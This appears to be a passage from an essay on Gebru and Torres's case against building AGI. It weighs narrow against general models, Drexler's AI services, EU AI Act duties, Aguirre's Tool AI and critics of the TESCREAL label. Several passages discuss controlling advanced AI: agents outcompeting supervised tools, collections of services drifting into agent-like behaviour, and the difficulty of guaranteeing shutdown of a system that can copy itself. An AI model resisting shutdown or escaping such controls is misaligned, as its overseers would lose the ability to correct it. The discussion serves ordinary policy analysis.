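| GPT-4.1, no examples | 21.5 | 29.8 | 25.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, no examples | 24.1 | 34.7 | 29.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, five examples | 29.5 | 31.0 | 30.2 |

The small model, with 418 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), beat every general model at translating from English until the researchers gave Gemini examples. All the scores are low. These general models now have successors, so the table may understate what current ones can do.

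Meta's researchers found a larger advantage for specialisation. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes translation models for 1,600 languages. Those with one to eight billion parameters matched or beat a general model with 70 billion. They also wrote coherent text in many languages that general models could partly understand but not write. This supports Gebru and Torres's point about cost, since a smaller model needs much less computing per use. But the researchers built their translators on Llama 3, a general-purpose model. If Meta had followed the stricter reading and never built Llama 3, it would have needed another way to make the translators.

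### Proteins, weather and the Riemann hypothesis

Some of the most valuable AI systems are narrow. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of a protein from its amino acid sequence. In a 2020 competition whose organisers kept the answers secret, it predicted most of the shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. GraphCast forecasts the weather, and Remi Lam and colleagues reported in Science in 2023 that it beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. Google DeepMind, which wants to build AGI, made both. Both systems fit step 5 very well, because the task is clear, there is plenty of data, and predictions can soon be checked against measurements.

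In mathematics, however, a general model has done what no specialised system had. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he found it with Claude, the company's general-purpose model. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

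Besides Claude, the proof relied on Alpöge's expert judgement and on Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified the 17 million lines of Lean the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). An outside mathematician's computer checks also confirmed the proof, according to Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean is a narrow tool with an exact specification, and a faulty step would have failed its check, so mathematicians didn't need to know whether Claude was reliable in general.

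This is strong evidence against the idea that narrow systems can already do everything useful that general ones do. A specialised prover might have found the proof, but none did. Alpöge's use of a general model also fits the looser reading of the abstract, since he used it for one defined task and the result could be tested. That approach works best when an answer is easier to check than to find. No tool like Lean exists to check whether a discharge letter leaves out something the patient's doctor needed to know.

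### The incentive to build general agents

Even if narrow systems could do most useful work, companies might still prefer general ones. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, made a related argument about Tool AI in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Branwen used the term for AI that only supplies information, while a person decides what to do. Aguirre, who recommends Tool AI in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), uses it for AI that people keep narrow or under human direction.

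Branwen gives two reasons why agents, which act for themselves, will outcompete systems that only make recommendations. The first is economic. A program that recommends trades and waits for someone's approval will usually lose money to one that trades immediately. The second is that acting makes a system more capable. An agent can choose which data to look at, which experiments to run and how long to keep calculating, so it can learn more from the same resources.

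Both reasons are plausible, and the leading AI companies now sell models that work as agents. But an agent need not be general. A trading program can act without supervision and contain no medical knowledge, while a chatbot that answers questions on every subject may take no action. Branwen's argument mainly challenges people who want to keep humans in charge of each decision, and it doesn't count against narrow systems without a further premise.

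Some of the evidence for general systems comes from Gebru herself. In her interview, she says potential customers told small language companies, "Come back to us when you have more linguistic coverage." Buyers would rather deal with one supplier, and a developer can spread the cost of one large model over many uses. What a model learns from one task can also help with another. For example, training on Efik improved the Nigerian translator's handling of Anaang. Byrnes's point about value also applies, because nobody can order a narrow tool for a job they have not thought of yet.

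Some incentives favour task-specific models. A company that translates millions of documents a day has good reason to choose Meta's eight-billion-parameter translator over a general model nearly nine times its size. But a person with a dozen different small jobs will probably choose the general model, because building a tool for each job would cost more than the jobs are worth.

Gebru and Torres could also reply that commercial success is poor evidence of safety. Governments can change the incentives, for instance by making companies liable for harm when they sell a system without stating its uses. But Branwen's argument suggests that urging researchers to work on defined tasks, as Gebru and Torres do in their abstract, will not be enough.

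### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks AI could cover a wide range of tasks without a general agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each provide a service and together could eventually do any task at a superhuman level. One of the services would be developing new services. Drexler thinks translation, for example, could become superhuman and remain safe. He also partly answers Branwen by arguing that competition gives people little reason to hand their strategic decisions to AI.

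Drexler's idea of a bounded service is looser than Gebru's idea of a specific tool. He thinks a translation system can safely draw on very broad knowledge of the world if its task stays limited, so a general-purpose model confined to translation could count as a bounded service.

But a collection of services could bring the testing problem back. Suppose each of 100 services has passed its own tests. If people can feed the output of one into another, there are 9,900 ways to run two different services in order and 970,200 ways to run three. Small failure rates also compound. If each service works 99% of the time and failures are independent, a chain of 20 works about 82% of the time.

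Failures in connected systems may not be independent. A hospital might connect a speech recogniser to a note-summarising program that its makers tested on accurate transcripts. If the recogniser invents passages, the summariser could turn them into fluent summaries that look trustworthy. Each program does a defined task, and the fault comes from the connection between them.

Engineers in other fields deal with this by testing the assembled product for its stated use. Aircraft engineers do not need to test every possible arrangement of parts, because airlines fly only the arrangement that regulators certified. The hospital could likewise test its two programs together on recordings of real consultations. Testing Gebru's federation of language companies would also be manageable, because testers could work through its list of languages.

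The whole problem returns if customers can ask for anything and software decides which services to combine, because that product would have no operational design domain, however narrow each service was. If one of the services can create new ones, the list of services is open-ended too.

Drexler's design would still have some advantages over a single general model. Engineers could inspect what passes between services, limit what each one can reach, and use one service to check another, much as Alpöge used Lean to check Claude's proof. Drexler says these measures would reduce the problem of controlling advanced AI but not solve it. He also says researchers need to study how to stop a collection of services from starting to behave like an agent.

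## Who shares the recommendation, and whether it needs the TESCREAL history

Drexler recommends bounded services because he worries about controlling advanced AI, which is not Gebru and Torres's main concern. Others who want the field to turn away from AGI also differ in their reasons. Some work on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and leaks of personal data. Others fear that people will lose control of advanced AI, or that it will kill everyone. Gebru belongs to the first group, and she and Torres count much of the second among the TESCREAL movements.

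### Specific goals instead of AGI

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) comes close to what Gebru and Torres request in their abstract, which is work on defined tasks. Its sixteen authors include Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Gebru. They describe six "traps" that keep researchers from choosing good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

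| Trap | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People share a term and overlook their disagreement about the goal |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague goals lead to experiments whose claims nobody can refute |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers treat political and ethical choices as purely technical |
| Goal lottery | Money, fashion or luck decides the goal, as when researchers chase top benchmark scores |
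| Generality debt | Researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for |
| Normalized exclusion | Affected communities and experts from other fields have no say in the goals |

They recommend that researchers state their goals very specifically, that the field pursue many goals in many ways, and that more communities and disciplines help choose those goals.

Under the heading "generality debt," Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a milder form of Gebru and Torres's testing argument. They say it is hard to test a system under standard operating conditions if its makers advertise it as a universal algorithm. The term is a play on technical debt, the extra work programmers create for themselves later by taking a shortcut now. It suggests that the work the developer put off can still be done later, as when a hospital defines and tests one use of a general-purpose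 model. Step 3 is stronger, because it implies that no amount of later work on the general system would be enough.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also don't ask everyone to stop trying to build AGI. They would spread computing power more evenly among different goals, which could leave some for AGI research. They accept that someone might find a way to keep AGI as a goal while avoiding the traps, and they think DeepMind's six levels go some way towards this. Their case does not depend on the eugenics thesis.

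Their advice is about research goals, so it has limited effect on products. A company could drop AGI from its charter, adopt twenty specific goals, and keep selling the same chatbot for every purpose.

### AGI as a sales argument

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argued in 2025 that AGI had become central to the industry's pitch to investors. If AGI is always said to be close, companies have a reason to keep raising money for data centres. The institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that will supposedly solve everything takes priority over any objection. It cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed the climate costs of AI because people were not going to solve climate change by cooperating anyway.

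AGI's promoters also make their pitch to governments. In January 2025, SoftBank's Masayoshi Son told President Trump that AGI was coming "very, very soon", according to Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. He was speaking at the launch of Stargate, a data-centre project SoftBank was helping to finance.

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that OpenAI will have achieved AGI when it has systems that can generate $100 billion in profits. Accountants could check this, but systems could meet the definition without being safe.

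Some of the institute's evidence looks weaker now. It cited a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and it endorsed the view that AI can only remix existing human work. That view is hard to reconcile with Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis. The point about sales does not depend on this evidence, since a company can exaggerate to raise money and still build something remarkable.

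### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

In April 2023, a year before the paper appeared, Gebru helped put a related argument to European lawmakers. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act placed most duties on "high-risk" AI and defined high risk by use, so a model with no predetermined use would have been exempt from those duties. Gebru and Torres treat the lack of a defined use as a reason for suspicion.

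Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023), in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*, asked the EU to close this gap by regulating data collection, training and testing as well as finished applications. They wanted the earlier stages covered because a firm that adapts someone else's model often cannot inspect the data behind it. More than 50 people and organisations signed, according to AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*.

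They also opposed an exception for developers whose instructions ruled out all high-risk uses. This matters for any law that would make companies state a scope, because a sentence in the small print would define the product's use without changing what people did with it.

The brief is a partial reply to the idea of setting a scope for each deployment. Gebru and her co-authors say that some harms, such as hateful text and leaks of private information from the training data, will occur no matter how later firms adapt the model. This claim is too strong for a tightly limited use, since hospital staff who check every summary should notice hateful text. But the hospital cannot remove private information from a model that another company trained.

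The brief does not call for a ban. It makes the testing point more cautiously than the 2024 paper, saying that it is difficult to ensure that a model works for every use because "tasks are too general".

It also defines general-purpose AI broadly enough to include speech recognition, because other systems can build on it. Speech recognition is Gebru's own example of a well-defined task, but one customer may use the transcripts to caption a comedy and another to record a patient's allergies. A mistake that is harmless in the captions could be fatal in the allergy record. Defining the task is therefore not enough for step 1, which requires a stated use.

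The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, wanted a similar rule. Its *FLI AI Act Trilogues* (2023) praises the European Parliament's draft for giving most responsibility to the builders of general-purpose systems, who have the money and knowledge to comply. The institute also asked lawmakers to cover systems that can plan over long periods or take actions such as creating dangerous chemicals.

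The EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission's *General FAQ* says providers of open-source models may be exempt from some of these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

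Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have further duties, and the law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. *Article 55* of the Act requires these providers to evaluate their models with standardised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that providers must also address threats to fundamental rights and loss of human control. The rules therefore cover concerns of both groups.

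The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

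In effect, European lawmakers decided that testing for foreseeable harms is useful even when a model has no defined use. It is too early to know whether those tests will be good enough. The EU has postponed its rules for many high-risk uses until December 2027, and for high-risk AI in regulated products until August 2028. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists scoring exams and sorting job applications among the high-risk uses. EU regulators are therefore enforcing rules for general-purpose models before most of the rules for defined uses, and the latter are closer to what Gebru and Torres recommend.

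### Aguirre's case for Tool AI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, opposes AGI because he expects people to lose control of it. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he asks humanity to "close the Gates" to superintelligence and to any system that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable at once.

He would allow systems with one of these properties, such as an auction-bidding bot (autonomous), a small language model (general) or the Go-playing program AlphaGo (capable). Systems with two of them would need much more careful management. The Future of Life Institute turns the same three properties into a score. AlphaFold scores 1 because it is better than any person at its task but neither autonomous nor general.

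Aguirre proposes enforcing the ban by limiting the computation used to train and run models. The appendices to *Keep the Future Human* would let an agency lower the limit if algorithms improved, or raise it if developers could prove that larger systems were safe.

This would leave a large AI industry. Aguirre's Tool AI includes general systems that answer questions without acting, general systems at human level, and collections of components that people can monitor, much like Drexler's services. He thinks people could manage these systems because people would make the important decisions themselves, and the makers of any system that acted alone would have to guarantee limits on what it could do. The guarantee would include an estimated probability of failure and a reason to believe the estimate, as in the safety cases that other industries use.

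Aguirre hopes that some guarantees will come from mathematical proof. In 2025 programmers could prove simple properties of short programs, and he expected AI to extend this to far more complex ones. Claude's 17-million-line proof suggests he was right about AI's ability to write formal proofs. But a proof establishes only what someone has stated exactly, and it is difficult to state mathematically that a person can always shut a system down, especially if the system can copy itself to other computers. So Aguirre's plan also needs a specification, at least of what a system must never do.

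He discusses other dangers of Tool AI, including help with chemical weapons, impersonation, job losses and personalised manipulation. His remedies include restricting the release of powerful models, labelling AI-generated content and providing some form of universal income. He concludes that such tools are "probably, in principle" manageable, provided they remain about as powerful as the best systems of the time. Leading models have become much more capable since then, so his conclusion no longer applies to them.

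Aguirre accepts that his plan would delay some cures, which he calls "a real cost". He thinks the delay is justified because humanity could still build AGI later, once someone knew how to do it safely, but might not recover from building it too early. This argument is reasonable for humanity as a whole, but less attractive to someone who is ill now.

Aguirre and Gebru would sort some systems differently. A chatbot that answers questions on every subject but takes no action is general without being autonomous, so Aguirre could permit it. Gebru and Torres would consider it unsafe because it is unscoped. Face recognition for the police is narrow, so it would probably get a low score from the Future of Life Institute, but Gebru considers it harmful. Aguirre and Gebru agree most clearly on AlphaFold, which both would accept, and on an autonomous AGI, which both would reject.

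Some effective altruists have noticed the common ground. In 2023, one recommended a recording of a talk by Gebru to others in the movement. The person expected many to agree with the last part, about why AGI is inherently unsafe, even though most of the talk criticised their community. The few replies were mixed. One person found the talk unremarkable but agreed that hype about AGI encourages companies to race, and thought Gebru was right to ask whether people who work on AI safety would serve everyone's interests.

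### Extinction and accountability

The two groups disagree most about warnings of extinction. In their abstract, Gebru and Torres write that the movement to build AGI uses the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability" while its systems harm marginalised groups. The AI Now Institute similarly argues that extinction warnings make flawed products seem all-powerful, encourage an arms race with China, and distract lawmakers from existing harms.

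This is a fair criticism of a company that warns about a future catastrophe while resisting rules for the product it sells today. It does not fit Aguirre, whose proposal would make companies more accountable. He would treat creating highly general, capable and autonomous AI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity with strict liability, so developers would have to pay for harm they caused even if they had been careful.

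It also doesn't show whether the warnings are true, since a warning can help a company raise money and still be correct. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible will see the subject as a distraction, and someone who expects AGI within three years will see a long argument about chatbots as one. Both can support tests before release, though they would test for different things.

### Critics of the label

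In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts that the idea of TESCREAL is sometimes useful. Brennan argues that Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research because he thinks AGI would kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths, but that both assume AI is one of the most important technologies for the future and that human minds are not unique. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

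But Brennan says that Torres, who has written more on the subject than Gebru, treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism or settling space. Brennan also notes that many people who work on AI have never heard of the movements.

Gebru and Torres have a partial answer to Brennan's counterexamples. According to Globaia's notes on the paper, not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all of the views, and many people working on AI don't realise how close they are to them. The thesis is about the ideologies behind the race to build AGI. This protects it from the counterexamples but makes it harder to test, because if people can spread an ideology without knowing it, historians need to show how it reached them.

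Brennan's other objection is about enforcement. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, but has also criticised Yudkowsky for backing a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that broke it. Brennan does not see how Torres's moratorium could work without a similar threat. This is a good objection to a worldwide ban, but it is weaker against Gebru and Torres's request that researchers choose different work. It is also weaker against a rule that companies must state and test the uses of what they sell, which the EU can enforce with fines.

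James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, criticise the TESCREAL label from the left. In a 2023 essay, they accused Gebru and Torres of explaining Silicon Valley in the style of a conspiracy theory. They share some of the criticisms of the movements and their wealthy funders, but say the label obscures each philosophy's progressive wing. They want the left to develop its own vision of future technology, and were still making the case in November 2025 on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times*.

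The charge of conspiracy seems too strong, because the movements do overlap and people can share ideas and friends without a secret plan. The point about progressive wings is more damaging, because if socialists and feminists have held transhumanist views, transhumanism alone does not explain why companies want AGI.

*Unsocial Intelligence* makes the criticism most relevant to engineering. It shows how much definitions of AGI vary, for instance on whether the machine needs a body and whether economic value is what counts. One proposed test is whether a machine can enter an average American home and make coffee. Engineers could test whether a robot was safe in a kitchen, so step 2 is wrong for anyone who wants only that. But most people who use such a test see passing it as a sign of wider ability, and the companies that want AGI hope to sell it for many other tasks.

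### What depends on the history

None of the six steps in the engineering argument refers to eugenics. Even if AI companies had taken the goal of AGI entirely from science fiction, engineers would still need to know what a system was for before they could test whether it was safe for that purpose. Gebru and Torres's history, if correct, doesn't make AGI any harder to test. Rejecting AGI because of where the idea came from would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin.

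People have reached similar conclusions without the TESCREAL history. Gebru and her co-authors did not use it in the 2023 brief. Khlaaf argues from safety engineering, and Byrnes accepts much of the premise even though he shares the fears of AI catastrophe that Gebru and Torres criticise.

Gebru and Torres use the history to explain why so many capable engineers want to build AGI and don't question that goal, even though it is, in their view, bad engineering. They argue that the TESCREAL movements inherited ideas from eugenics about superior intelligence and a perfected future, which made AGI seem obviously desirable. Brennan's comparison with Republicans and Democrats supports a modest version of this argument, since people rarely question an assumption that everyone around them shares.

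The AI Now Institute explains the race to build AGI by the profit motive alone, without TESCREAL ideology. *Unsocial Intelligence* traces the ambition to build human-level AI at least as far back as the plans for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field got its name. Globaia dates transhumanism as a movement to the late 1980s, so the TESCREAL movements cannot have invented the goal, though they may have helped to revive it. Gebru and Torres can accept this because their claim is about the present race. Ideology and profit may also both play a part, with ideology motivating some founders and profit motivating their investors.

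*Unsocial Intelligence* also describes a more direct link between AGI and the history of intelligence testing. Some definitions of AGI borrow from research on human general intelligence, and critics have long called the tests used in that research racist and ableist. Someone designing an AI benchmark can check whether the benchmark repeats those tests' faults without taking a view on effective altruism.

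The history could also affect how much weight regulators give to promises about AGI. If they compare harms with benefits, a promised cure for every disease could outweigh almost any risk. Evidence that the promise began as an article of faith would be a reason to discount it. But regulators should ask for evidence of the benefits whoever promises them.

Combining the two arguments has a drawback. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a critical forum post, notes that debate about the accusation has mostly been about whether it is fair to group the movements together. Brennan's essay, for example, does not discuss testing. Effective altruists who dismiss the paper because its title mentions eugenics may never read the part they are most likely to agree with.
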